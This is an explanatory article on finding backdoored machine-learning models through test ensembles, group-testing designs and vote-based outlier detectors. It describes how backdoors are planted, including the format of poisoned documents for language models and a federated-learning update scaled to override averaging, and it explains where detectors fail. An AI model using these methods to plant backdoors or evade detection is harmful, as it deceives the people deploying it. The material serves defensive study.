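# Test ensembles for finding backdoored models: how they are built and how reliably they detect

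## Backdoors, ensembles and the idea of a test ensemble

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a machine-learning model. It appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern, phrase or feature the attacker has chosen. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so testing it on ordinary inputs doesn't reveal the backdoor. A test ensemble groups the suspect model with other models so that a tester can look for signs of a backdoor in their merged or compared behaviour. The term comes from *DOBEL* (2025), a method for finding backdoors in ensemble learning, but most of the relevant research uses other names, such as group testing or differential testing.

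### How poisoned data makes a backdoor

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its outputs match the answers attached to the training examples. This procedure doesn't distinguish planted examples from legitimate ones, so an attacker who can add examples can teach the model a second rule alongside the intended one.

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave what became the standard image example of a backdoor. They used a network that detects US traffic signs and 8,612 images of stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto copies of some training images, changed the label from "stop" to "speed limit", and trained the network on the original and altered images together. The network then classified 90.3% of stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit signs. When they stuck a real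 Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The 90.3% is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoored model does what the attacker wants. Accuracy on clean inputs is measured separately, and it barely changed. The honestly trained network scored 90.0% and the backdoored one 89.3%. A third network, with a picture of a flower as its trigger, scored 90.2%.

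Gu and colleagues also explain why a backdoored model can pass validation. Their buyer holds back a validation set and accepts the model if its accuracy on that set reaches some target *a\**. The attacker has to meet that target and also change the output on inputs that carry the trigger. These requirements apply to different inputs, so a validation set without stickered signs doesn't constrain what the network does with them, however large the set is.

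Language models are open to the same attack, and a few hundred poisoned documents can be enough. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger string, then 400 to 900 randomly drawn tokens (the word fragments that such models read and write). With 250 of these documents in the training data, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

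In a variant where the trigger switched the model's output from English to German, Souly and colleagues also tried strings that resembled the trigger without matching it, and the model mostly kept responding in English. This suggests that testers are unlikely to find a backdoor by trying strings that are merely close to its trigger. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the German backdoor, but they did not test whether such backdoors survive the safety training that a commercial model would normally receive.

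Triggers can take many forms besides a fixed string. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) lists triggers that range from a rare token such as "cf" in front of a film review to archaic English, or exclamation marks in place of full stops. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites earlier research in which the trigger is a set of short strings scattered across a conversation, or the act of fine-tuning the model. A tester cannot list all of these in advance, and reading what the model writes unprompted does not help much either. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes 512 unprompted outputs from a model with a backdoor tied to Harry Potter. Only one was related to the backdoor, and using that output as a prompt would not have activated the backdoor.

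### Combining members, and how a backdoored one gets in

An ensemble is a set of models, called members, that are combined to give one answer. The simplest way to combine them is a vote, in which each member gives an answer and the ensemble returns the most common one. *Selecting and Combining Large Language Models for Scalable Code Clone Detection* (2025) also lists weighted votes, in which some members' answers count more, and averaging of output scores. When scores are averaged, each of *K* members assigns a probability to every possible answer *y*, and the ensemble picks the answer with the highest mean, (1/*K*) Σ *p*ₖ(*y*). One can also average the members' model weights, *W* = (1/*K*) Σ *W*ₖ, a method that *Ensemble Learning for Large Language Models in Text and Code Generation* (2025) calls weight merging. This produces a single new model, so there are no separate answers to inspect.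 Unlike voting, weight averaging normally requires members to have the same architecture.

People build ensembles because the members' mistakes tend to cancel out. If five members are each right 90% of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 99% of the time. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the gains are larger when the members make different errors. Members that share a backdoor make the same error on the same inputs.

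*Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes backdoors that come from third-party datasets, training platforms and finished models. Any of these can introduce a backdoored member into an ensemble. If each member trains on its own portion of the data, a single poisoned portion backdoors only one member, whereas poison in a shared dataset can give every member the same backdoor.

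Another route is federated learning, in which many participants train copies of a joint model on their own private data and a server averages what they send back. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, showed how little protection the averaging gives. In each round the server computes

*G*′ = *G* + (η/*n*) Σ (*L*ᵢ − *G*),

where *G* is the current joint model, *L*ᵢ is the model that participant *i* returns, *n* is the number of participants and η is a learning rate. An attacker who wants the joint model to become some backdoored model *X* returns *G* + (*n*/η)(*X* − *G*). The factor *n*/η undoes the averaging, and as long as the honest changes roughly cancel or are small, the new joint model lands close to *X*. One attacker, selected in one round, was enough for a joint model with 100% accuracy on the backdoor task.

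Without that scaling trick, the number of participants with poisoned data matters more. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, studied participants who follow the rules but unknowingly hold some poisoned data. At a fixed poison ratio, increasing the share of such participants from 10% to 40% raised the attack success rate from under 1% to over 60%.

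The last route is through downloaded models. *BadMerging* (2024) describes an attack in which one contributed model, built to survive weight averaging, compromises the whole merged model. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on the sharing site Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November 2026, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), though one of the files was still available from another service, Ollama. A backdoored model could spread the same way, but these five were not backdoored in the sense used here. The malicious content was in the file and in the template that formats a user's prompts, not in the trained weights, so comparing the models'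 weights would not have exposed it.

### A five-member vote

Suppose five classifiers vote on a photograph of a stop sign with the yellow square on it. One of them has the backdoor from the traffic-sign experiment and the other four are clean. The four clean classifiers output "stop", the backdoored one outputs "speed limit", and the majority vote is correct. Even a tester lucky enough to use the exact trigger will miss the backdoored classifier if they record only the ensemble's final output.

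Now let three members share the backdoor. The vote goes 3 to 2 for "speed limit" and the attacker wins.

Real classifiers also make ordinary mistakes, which can hide the effect of a backdoor. Suppose each clean member is right on such photographs 90% of the time, independently of the others, and a backdoored member always gives the attacker's answer. The chance that the majority is correct is then 99% with no backdoored members, 95% with one, 73% with two and zero with three. A tester could easily blame a difficult batch of photographs for the drop from 99% to 95%.

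The outcome of a vote depends on how many members respond to the same trigger. If three members had three unrelated triggers, each trigger would still lose the vote 4 to 1, and the ensemble would look as sound as it did with one backdoored member. The rule for combining the members' outputs also matters. Suppose the four clean members are unsure and each give "stop" 0.6 and "speed limit" 0.4, while the backdoored member gives 0 and 1. The vote is still 4 to 1 for "stop", but the averaged scores are 0.48 for "stop" and 0.52 for "speed limit", so with averaging, a single backdoored member changes the result.

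Experiments on federated learning show a similar threshold. Zhao and colleagues tested Krum and FreqFed, two defences that filter out suspicious updates. Both kept the attack success rate near zero while most participants had clean data, but failed once those participants were no longer a majority.

### Three designs for a test ensemble

A test ensemble has to expose a single backdoored member, which an ensemble built for accuracy tends to mask. It can be designed to do this in three broad ways.

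One approach is to merge suspect models into groups and test each group as if it were a single model. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) applies this to federated learning, where privacy rules may forbid the server to look at any one participant's model. The server places participants in overlapping groups, sees only the merged model of each group, and uses the pattern of failed tests to infer which participants are probably malicious. This reduces the number of tests because one clean result can clear several suspects together. However, the tester needs the backdoor to survive the merging, which is the opposite of what an ordinary user of ensembles wants. If four clean models dilute a backdoored fifth until its effect disappears, the group passes and the backdoor goes undetected.

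Another approach is to keep the suspect models separate and compare them with one another. Jia (2025), in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, considers a customer who rents training from several cloud providers, has them repeat some of the same training steps, and looks for updates that differ substantially. When half of the providers inserted their own backdoors, the method correctly identified 99.6% of the malicious providers. Shicht and Cassuto (2025), in *Detecting Erroneous Classifiers in Batch Distributed Inference*, compare the members' answers instead, both when the tester knows how often each pair of members normally agrees and when the tester does not.

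The outliers in a comparison can be the clean models, as in the five-member vote with three backdoored members. Comparison can also look for unusual similarity. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FedGraph*, found that malicious participants who pursue the same backdoor send unusually similar updates, while honest participants' updates vary more. Their method uses the pattern of these similarities to separate malicious from honest participants. It too assumes that fewer than half of the participants are malicious, and without some such assumption it is hard to see how comparison alone could tell which group is clean.

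The remaining design avoids this problem by using reference models, also called shadow models, which the tester already knows to be clean or deliberately backdoored. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026) describe a setting that suits this design, in which a consumer-protection authority goes "mystery shopping" by ordering a model from a provider, specifying the training data, and testing what comes back. Because the authority knows both the clean data and the training recipe, it can train its own models and learn what an honest result looks like. The design requires the tester to train these extra models and to have knowledge that someone who downloads a stranger's model usually lacks.

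All of these are easily confused with an ensemble of detectors, whose members are tests rather than models. A tester might run one program that searches a model for possible triggers and another that inspects its weights, then combine the two results. This can be sensible, but it involves only one suspect model, so it doesn't help the tester decide how many models to put together or which ones.

### Counting a detector's errors

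A detector can fail in two ways. A missed detection is a backdoored model that it passes as clean, and a false alarm is a clean model that it flags as backdoored. Suppose it examines 100 models, 20 of them backdoored, with these results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Clean | 8 | 72 | 80 |

The missed-detection rate is 4 out of 20, or 20%, and the false-alarm rate is 8 out of 80, or 10%. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right, here 88 out of 100, or 88%. Youden's J is the true positive rate plus the true negative rate minus 1, which gives 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7. A perfect detector has a J of 1. A detector that passed every model would have a J of 0 but an accuracy of 80%, because accuracy depends on prevalence, the share of models under test that are backdoored.

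Most detectors give each model a score and flag it if the score is above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more backdoored models, so every figure so far depends on it. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one. If two backdoored models score 0.9 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the detector ranks five of the six pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. A tester who must accept or reject a particular model still needs a threshold, and a high AUROC does not guarantee that anyone has found a good one.

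Published error rates also use different denominators. Missed detections are usually divided by the number of malicious participants, and false alarms by the number of honest ones. Xhemrishi and colleagues divide both by the total number of participants. With their method, the four missed models in the table would give a missed-detection rate of 4% instead of 20%.

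## Theory: testing suspect models in overlapping groups

Merging suspect models and testing the result is a form of group testing. Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2019), in *Group Testing*, trace the method to the United States in the 1940s, when the army had to screen large numbers of conscripts for syphilis. Almost all were healthy, so most individual tests came back negative and yielded little information. In 1943 Robert Dorfman proposed mixing the blood of several soldiers and testing the mixture. A negative result clears everyone in the pool. After a positive result, doctors test each soldier in the pool separately.

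The saving depends on prevalence. With pools of *m* people, of whom a share *q* are infected, Dorfman's scheme needs on average

1/*m* + 1 − (1 − *q*)^*m*

tests per person. The 1/*m* is each person's share of the pooled test, and the rest is the chance that the pool is positive and the person needs a separate test. At 1% prevalence, pools of 11 bring the cost down to about 0.20 tests per person. At 10%, pools of four need 0.59, and above about 31% no pool size beats testing everyone separately.

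A tester with a batch of suspect models can do the same by merging their weights or averaging their outputs. The tester may do this to save work, or because the models can't be tested individually. The server that Xhemrishi and colleagues study has access only to merged groups, so it can't run the individual tests in Dorfman's second stage and needs overlapping groups instead.

### Five models in two groups

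The tester records the design in an assignment matrix, which has a row for each group and a column for each model. An entry is 1 if the model belongs to the group and 0 if it doesn't. Xhemrishi and colleagues give a small example:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A group's true status is positive if at least one of its members is backdoored. If *d*ⱼ is 1 when model *j* is backdoored and 0 when it is clean, the status of group 1 is *d*₁ OR *d*₂ OR *d*₄, and the status of group 2 is *d*₂ OR *d*₃ OR *d*₅.

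Decoding means working back from the group results to the models. If the tests make no errors, there are four cases:

| Group 1 | Group 2 | Which models could be backdoored | If exactly one is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | None | Impossible |
| Positive | Clean | 1, 4 or both | 1 or 4 |
| Clean | Positive | 3, 5 or both | 3 or 5 |
| Positive | Positive | 25 different combinations | 2 |

A clean group clears all its members, so the middle two rows are short. When both groups are positive, 25 of the 32 possible combinations remain. A tester who knows that exactly one model is backdoored can still identify it as model 2, because only model 2 is in both groups.

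Without that knowledge, the tester can use prevalence. Suppose each model independently has a 10% chance of being backdoored. If both groups test positive, the chance rises to 75% for model 2, which is in both groups, and to 20% for each of the others. Model 2's chance is higher because one backdoored model shared by both groups is a more likely explanation than a separate one in each.

If model 2 is backdoored, both groups are positive regardless of the other four models, so no decoder can determine whether model 1 is also backdoored. Aldridge and colleagues call an item masked when every group that contains it also contains another bad item.

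### Group size and contaminated groups

Suppose *k* of *n* models are backdoored and the tester picks *g* of the *n* at random. The chance that the whole group is clean is

C(*n* − *k*, *g*) / C(*n*, *g*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. For 15 models this gives:

| Backdoored models | Group of 2 | Group of 4 | Group of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
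| 3 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

Testing a larger group clears more models if none of them is backdoored, but a larger group is more likely to include a backdoored model. A single test yields the most information when both results are about equally likely. With 15 models, that means testing groups of seven or eight if one model is backdoored, groups of three if three are, and groups of two if five are.

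The tester has to choose the group size before knowing how many models are backdoored. A wrong guess about that number adds only moderately to the groups needed, at least in large populations. For random groups and a decoder that flags every model not found in a clean group, a formula in Aldridge and colleagues implies that guessing half the true number raises the number of groups needed by 36%, and guessing twice the true number raises it by 21%.

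A design fails completely when every group contains at least one backdoored model. Every test then comes back positive, so no model is cleared, and the results are the same as if every model were backdoored. In this case, the decoder of Xhemrishi and colleagues flags every participant, including the honest ones.

If three of the 15 models are backdoored, a tester using eight groups of four can expect an average of 2.9 clean groups, but only 1.2 if five are. Xhemrishi and colleagues therefore limit the probability that every group is contaminated and calculate how many malicious participants a given matrix allows within that limit. Their design of eight groups of four allows up to five at a limit of 20%.

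These figures assume that the backdoored models are assigned to the matrix's columns at random. An attacker who knows the matrix and can choose a column needs far fewer backdoored models. In the five-model example, one backdoored model in column 2 contaminates everything. The tester can prevent this by shuffling the models among the columns after the attacker has chosen which models to backdoor. Aldridge and colleagues note that a random shuffle gives the same average error whichever models are backdoored.

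### The number of groups

Each group gives a yes-or-no result, so eight groups can produce at most 2⁸ = 256 patterns of results. There are 105 possible pairs of backdoored models among 15, but 455 possible sets of three. Some sets of three must therefore produce the same pattern, so eight groups cannot always identify three backdoored models.

This is the counting bound. In the form that Aldridge and colleagues give, the probability of identifying exactly the right set from *T* tests is at most

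2^*T* / C(*n*, *k*).

With eight groups and 15 models, the bound is 56% if three models are backdoored and 9% if five are. It reaches 100% only at nine groups for three backdoored models and 12 groups for five. With that many groups, a tester who is allowed to test all 15 models separately saves very little by grouping them.

The bound holds for every design and every decoder, even when the tester chooses later groups based on earlier results, but meeting it doesn't guarantee success. Suppose the tester lays out the 15 models in a four-by-four grid with one cell empty and treats each row and each column as a group, for eight groups in total. A single backdoored model makes one row and one column test positive, and it sits where they cross.

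Now suppose two models are backdoored, in different rows and different columns. Two rows and two columns are positive, and they cross at four cells, which form the corners of a rectangle. Unless one of those cells is the empty one, the tester has four candidates and can't tell which are backdoored, because either pair of opposite corners would produce the same results. So this design can fail with only two backdoored models, even though 105 is well below 256.

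Which models are flagged depends on the decoding rule. The simplest rule flags every model that appears in no clean group. Here it flags all four candidates, catching both backdoored models but also flagging two clean ones. A more cautious rule flags a model only if it is the sole remaining candidate in some positive group. Each positive row and column has two candidates, so this rule flags none and misses both backdoored models. Aldridge and colleagues also describe a decoder that looks for the smallest set of bad items that would explain all the results. In the grid it finds two such sets, and the results give no basis for choosing between them.

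If individual tests are allowed, four of them will show which models are backdoored, for a total of 12 tests instead of 15. If they aren't, the tester can put the models in different groups and test again. *SMTFL* (2025) describes a federated-learning method in which all three participants in a group receive the same score, so honest participants can be blamed along with a malicious one. The server can tell them apart by placing the three in different groups in later rounds.

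### Designs from error-correcting codes

An error-correcting code adds check bits to a message so that the receiver can correct transmission errors. The receiver recalculates the checks, and the pattern of failed checks, called the syndrome, indicates which bits have flipped. A parity-check matrix lists which bits enter which check. Finding backdoored models from group tests is much the same problem, with backdoored models in place of flipped bits and groups in place of checks, so Xhemrishi and colleagues use parity-check matrices as assignment matrices.

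If exactly one of the 15 models is backdoored, four groups are enough to identify it. Each model gets a four-digit binary number from 1 to 15, and each group contains the models that have a 1 in one of the four places. The four results, with 1 for positive and 0 for negative, are the digits of the backdoored model's number. For model 6, which is 0110 in binary, only the second and third groups are positive.

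This fails when two models are backdoored. If they are models 1 and 2, numbered 0001 and 0010, the result is 0011, which points to model 3. The tester can detect this by adding four more groups, each containing the models that have a 0 in a given place. One backdoored model then makes exactly four of the eight groups positive. Two or more make at least five positive, because their numbers differ in at least one place and both groups for that place contain a backdoored model. Aldridge and colleagues describe this arrangement as a building block of a fast decoding method called SAFFRON. With it, the tester can identify a single backdoored model and tell when there are more, but can't always tell which ones they are.

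Identifying two backdoored models requires a design in which any two models share few groups, much as the codewords of a good code differ from one another in many positions. Adding four groups to the grid produces such a design. The rows and columns are numbered from 0 to 3, and each new group contains the models whose row and column numbers add up to the same remainder when divided by 4. Every model then belongs to three groups and shares at most one of them with any other model. Two backdoored models can contaminate at most two of a clean model's three groups, so the remaining group clears it. If the tests make no errors, these 12 groups always identify up to two backdoored models among the 15.

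Aldridge and colleagues describe a more general version of the same idea, a construction by Kautz and Singleton that gives each item a codeword and forms a group for every possible symbol at each position. In the grid, an item's codeword consists of its row, column and remainder.

Guaranteeing a correct result takes many more groups as the number of backdoored models, *k*, rises. Aldridge and colleagues cite a lower bound showing that the simplest decoding rule needs at least 14 groups to work every time with up to three backdoored models among 15. When the total number of models, *n*, is large, the number of groups needed for certainty grows roughly with *k*². If the tester accepts a small chance of error, random designs can work with a number of groups proportional to *k* log *n*.

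A code's guarantees don't automatically carry over to group testing. Two flipped bits in the same parity check cancel out, so the check passes, but a group with two backdoored models still tests positive. The tester therefore has to evaluate how a parity-check matrix performs as a group design.

Overlap can also reduce privacy. If a server has the sum of models A, B and C and the sum of A, B, C and D, it can subtract the first from the second to recover D. Xhemrishi and colleagues measure privacy by the smallest number of models in any combination that the server can extract from the group sums. In the five-model example, subtracting one sum from the other removes model 2 and leaves a mixture of the other four. The smallest mixture the server can extract still contains three models, so the overlap doesn't reduce privacy in that case.

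### Dilution

So far we have assumed that a single backdoored model makes its group test positive, however many clean models the group contains. Real tests may not be that sensitive. Aldridge and colleagues mention that a large amount of healthy blood could dilute the signs of syphilis until the test no longer detects them. Merging models can similarly dilute a backdoor.

Suppose the tester sends a triggered input to every member of a group and averages their scores for the attacker's target class. A backdoored member gives that class a score of 1, and a clean member gives it 0.02. With one backdoored member, the mean is 0.265 in a group of four but only 0.040 in a group of 50, compared with 0.02 in a clean group. The mean for a group of *g* models with one backdoored member is 0.02 + 0.98/*g*, so a tester who flags any group that scores above 0.1 will catch the backdoor in groups of up to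 12. A majority vote would miss the backdoor in a group of four or 50, as it did with five members.

Averaged weights don't follow such a simple formula, because a network's output isn't proportional to its weights, so the tester has to measure the effect. In federated learning, the tester has an advantage over a lone attacker, because the backdoor is useful only if it survives the merging of all the participants' models, and a small group dilutes it less. One malicious participant among 15 makes up a fifteenth of the full merge but a quarter of a group of four. With several attackers, this advantage can disappear. If five of the 15 participants share a backdoor, they make up a third of the full merge, so a group of four that contains only one of them dilutes the backdoor more than the full merge does.

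Aldridge and colleagues discuss two ways to model groups that pass the test despite containing bad items. In the dilution model, each bad item independently goes unnoticed with some probability ϑ, so a group with ℓ bad items passes with probability ϑ^ℓ. If ϑ is 0.3, the test misses 30% of groups with one backdoored member and 9% of groups with two. This probability doesn't depend on the number of clean members, so a group of four and a group of 50 are equally likely to be missed if they have the same number of backdoored members.

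The threshold model, in which the result depends on the share of bad items in the group, fits the averaged scores better. The test is positive if that share is above an upper threshold and negative if it is below a lower one. If the share is between the thresholds, positive and negative results are equally likely. A majority vote behaves much like a threshold test with both thresholds at one half.

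### Noisy results and an unknown number of backdoored models

When tests can be wrong, a clean result no longer proves that the models in a group are clean. In the earlier example of five models in two groups, each model has a 10% chance of being backdoored before testing. If group 1 tests positive and group 2 tests clean, and the tests are perfect, then models 2, 3 and 5 are clean, and models 1 and 4 each have a 53% chance of being backdoored. If each result instead has a 5% chance of being wrong, the rate that Xhemrishi and colleagues assume in their decoder, the chance falls to 42% for models 1 and 4 and rises to 3% for model 2. There is also an 18% chance that all five models are clean and the positive result was a false alarm.

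To get these figures, the tester takes every possible set of backdoored models and multiplies its prior probability by the probability of the observed results if exactly those models were backdoored. The chance that model 1 is backdoored is the sum of these products for the sets that contain it, divided by the sum for all sets. A computer can easily handle the 32 possible sets for five models or the 32,768 for 15, but 30 models have more than a billion. Xhemrishi and colleagues use a quicker method, the forward-backward algorithm, which adds the models one at a time and tracks only which groups are contaminated so far. With eight groups, it considers at most 256 states at each step.

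A rule that is simpler to compute is to find the share of a model's groups that test positive and flag the model if that share is about as high as expected for a backdoored model, given the test's error rate. This works best when each model belongs to many groups. With 15 models in eight groups of four, each model belongs to about two groups on average, so one wrong result can change half the evidence about it.

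Noise also reduces the number of models that a design can identify. A yes-or-no result carries at most one bit of information if it is always right, but at most 0.71 bits if it is wrong 5% of the time. Eight of these noisy results carry at most 5.7 bits, and identifying one pair out of 105 takes 6.7 bits. So even with only two backdoored models, the tester is on average at least as uncertain after eight tests as if two equally likely pairs remained.

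The decoder also needs the prevalence to calculate these probabilities, but the tester usually doesn't know it. Xhemrishi and colleagues estimate the number of malicious participants by choosing the number that makes the observed count of clean results most probable. With eight groups of four, for example, an average of 5.9 groups are clean if one of the 15 participants is malicious and 2.9 if three are, so three clean results suggest about three malicious participants.

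They then use the estimate in one of two ways. One decoder flags each participant whose odds of being malicious exceed a threshold that depends on the estimated prevalence and on how the tester weighs missed detections against false alarms. The other ranks the participants by suspicion and flags the estimated number of malicious participants from the top of the list. Even with a perfect ranking, this second decoder misses a malicious participant if the estimate is one too low and flags an honest one if it is one too high.

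Such mistakes are more likely when many participants are malicious. The average number of clean groups is 1.9 with four malicious participants, 1.2 with five and 0.7 with six. Consecutive averages differ by less than one group, so a single wrong test result can change the estimate.

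## Theory: finding the odd member by its votes, and the limits of detection

A tester who can see every member's answers can look for one that keeps disagreeing with the rest, without merging models into groups. Shicht and Cassuto calculated how well this exposes a single faulty classifier. In their model, *M* classifiers each answer 0 or 1 to the same *N* inputs. Each is right with probability α, and their mistakes are independent. One member is faulty, and each of its answers is flipped with probability *e* before reaching the tester. Detection depends on *M*, *N*, α and *e*.

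### Three detectors

The simplest detector compares each member's answer to an input with the majority answer of the other *M* − 1 members and counts a discrepancy if the two differ. It adds up each member's discrepancies over all *N* inputs and picks the member with the highest total. Shicht and Cassuto call this detector blind because the tester needs no prior information about the members.

Another detector measures how much less often each pair of members agrees than it should. The tester has to know how often each pair agrees when neither member is faulty, perhaps from earlier data. Two members that are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of inputs. If one of them starts flipping 10% of its answers, they agree on only 75.6%. When one member flips a fraction *e* of its answers, a pair's agreement falls from *w* to *w* − *e*(2*w* − 1), so dividing the drop by 2*w* − 1 gives an estimate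 of *e*. The detector averages this estimate over all of a member's pairs and picks the member with the highest average. In an ensemble of *M* members, the faulty member scores *e* on average, and a clean member scores *e*/(*M* − 1), because only one of its pairs includes the faulty member. With five members and a 10% flip rate, these scores are 0.10 and 0.025.

The last detector is a likelihood-ratio test. For each member *i*, it compares how probable the observations are at the normal rates with how probable they are at the rates that fit them best. The logarithm of this ratio is

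*N* [*D*(*q*ᵢ ‖ *p*ᵢ) + Σ *D*(*q*ᵢⱼ ‖ *p*ᵢⱼ)],

where *p*ᵢ is the member's normal rate of answering 1, *p*ᵢⱼ is its normal rate of agreement with member *j*, and *q*ᵢ and *q*ᵢⱼ are the rates that the tester observes. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two rates are equal and grows as they move apart. The detector takes the member with the largest value and declares it faulty only if that value exceeds a threshold. The other two detectors have no threshold and always pick someone, so they accuse a clean member whenever the whole ensemble is clean.

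Shicht and Cassuto calculated how often the blind detector succeeds with 200 inputs and ensembles of 4, 6 and 10 members that are each right 70% of the time. When the flip rate *e* is zero, the detector picks at random, choosing any given member about one time in *M*. Its success rises with *e*. Larger ensembles do better at higher flip rates but worse at very low ones, where their additional clean members make a mistaken pick more likely.

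They also trained four neural networks to tell odd from even handwritten digits. In each batch of 100, 200 or 300 images, they flipped some of one randomly chosen network's answers, removed whichever network the blind detector picked, and let the others vote. Once the flip rate was large enough, the vote was nearly as accurate as when they always removed the right network. Without detection, the vote's accuracy fell in proportion to the flip rate. The experiment measures the accuracy of the vote, not how often the detector was right. Random flips are also a much simpler fault than a backdoor.

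### The size of the signal

Suppose that in an all-clean ensemble a member disagrees with the majority of the others at rate *p*. If that member starts flipping answers at rate *e*, it disagrees in two situations. Either it would have disagreed anyway and doesn't flip, which has probability *p*(1 − *e*), or it would have agreed and does flip, which has probability (1 − *p*)*e*. Together these come to

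*p* + *e*(1 − 2*p*).

The signal is therefore a gap of *e*(1 − 2*p*) between the faulty member's rate and the normal one.

Adding members makes the majority more reliable, which lowers *p*, but only down to the members' own error rate. For members that are right 90% of the time, *p* is 0.122 in an ensemble of four, 0.107 in one of six and 0.101 in one of ten, so more members would barely lower it further. Adding members helps more when they are weaker. If they are right 70% of the time and *e* is 0.2, the faulty member's disagreement rate exceeds a clean member's by 0.032 in an ensemble of four and by 0.060 in one of ten. Both gaps are slightly smaller than the formula gives because the faulty member's vote also counts toward the majority used to judge the clean members.

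The tester can only estimate these rates from a finite number of inputs. The standard deviation of one member's observed rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). If *p* is 0.10 and *e* is 0.02, the gap is 0.016, and it equals three standard deviations when *N* is about 3,200. Other flip rates, again with *p* at 0.10, give:

| Flip rate *e* | Gap | Inputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 130 |
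| 0.02 | 0.016 | 3,200 |
| 0.002 | 0.0016 | 320,000 |

Dividing the flip rate by ten multiplies the number of inputs needed by a hundred. Even at three standard deviations, the test can pick the wrong member, because the clean members' rates fluctuate too. In an ensemble of ten, one of the nine clean members will have the highest total about one time in ten.

### From random flips to a backdoor

For a backdoor, *e* is roughly the attack success rate times the share of probe inputs that carry the trigger. With an attack success rate of 90% and a trigger in 2.2% of the probes, *e* is 0.02, and about 70 of the 3,200 probes carry the trigger. If none of the probes carries the trigger, *e* is zero. The backdoored member then disagrees as often as a clean one would, so adding members or more trigger-free inputs will not help detect it.

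Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculated how many inputs a tester needs to encounter the trigger. If a share *t* of the inputs contains it, ln(1/η)/*t* random inputs are enough to include at least one that does with probability 1 − η. For a share of 2% and a probability of 95%, that is 150 inputs. The tester in the example needs about 20 times as many before the trigger stands out in the totals. Srivastava also showed that choosing each input based on earlier answers doesn't improve the odds when the triggers are scattered unpredictably. After *m* inputs, the chance of having hit a trigger is still at most *mt*.

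The flip model assumes that flips are random and independent of the input, but a backdoor pushes triggered inputs towards the attacker's target class, which changes these numbers. If the true answer is already the target class, the backdoored member gives the right answer and agrees with the majority. If the tester adds the trigger to random inputs in a two-class task and half of them already belong to the target class, the gap halves and the tester needs about 12,700 inputs instead of 3,200. Adding the trigger only to inputs from the other class avoids this loss, if the tester knows which class is the target.

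With more than two classes, the tester can also record which wrong answer each member gives. If there are ten classes and a clean member's 10% of disagreements are spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, it chooses each wrong class on about 1.1% of inputs. A backdoor with *e* = 0.02 roughly triples that rate for the target class, and about 250 inputs are enough to make the increase three standard deviations. Real mistakes are less evenly spread, and a tester who has to check every class needs a somewhat stricter threshold.

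The blind detector also assumes that all the clean members are equally accurate. When the majority is nearly always right, a member's disagreement rate is its error rate, so a clean member with 88.4% accuracy among others with 90% produces the same gap of 0.016 as the backdoor in the example. The two detectors that use each pair's normal rate of agreement can allow for such differences, but only if the tester measured those rates when the members were clean.

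### Shared backdoors and shared mistakes

The theoretical model has only one faulty member. When most members share a backdoor, the clean ones become the outliers, as in the five-member vote, and the blind detector picks one of them. If five of ten members share the backdoor and none makes other mistakes, every member disagrees with the majority of the other nine on a triggered input, because those nine include five members from the opposite group and only four from the member's own.

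In *Universal Outlier Hypothesis Testing*, Li, Nitinawarat and Veeravalli (2013) studied a more general form of the problem, in which a tester has several sequences of observations, most of which follow one unknown distribution, and wants to find the outliers. Their test leaves out each sequence in turn and picks the one whose removal makes the rest most alike. If there is exactly one outlier among three or more sequences, the probability of error falls exponentially as the sequences get longer, even though the tester knows neither the typical distribution nor the outlier's. An adapted test can also handle an unknown number of outliers if they all follow the same distribution. If the outliers can differ from one another and their number is unknown, no test can guarantee exponentially falling error for every set of distributions.

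Later research has kept similar restrictions. *Exponentially Consistent Outlier Hypothesis Testing for Continuous Sequences* (2024) proves that there is a penalty for not knowing the number of outliers, and *Exponentially Consistent Low Complexity Tests for Outlier Hypothesis Testing* (2025) assumes that outliers make up less than half of the sequences. As Shicht and Cassuto point out, this theory doesn't apply directly to votes, because it uses only how often each value appears in a sequence. A member whose answers are half 0s and half 1s still gives half of each after random flips, so the tester has to compare the members' answers to the same inputs.

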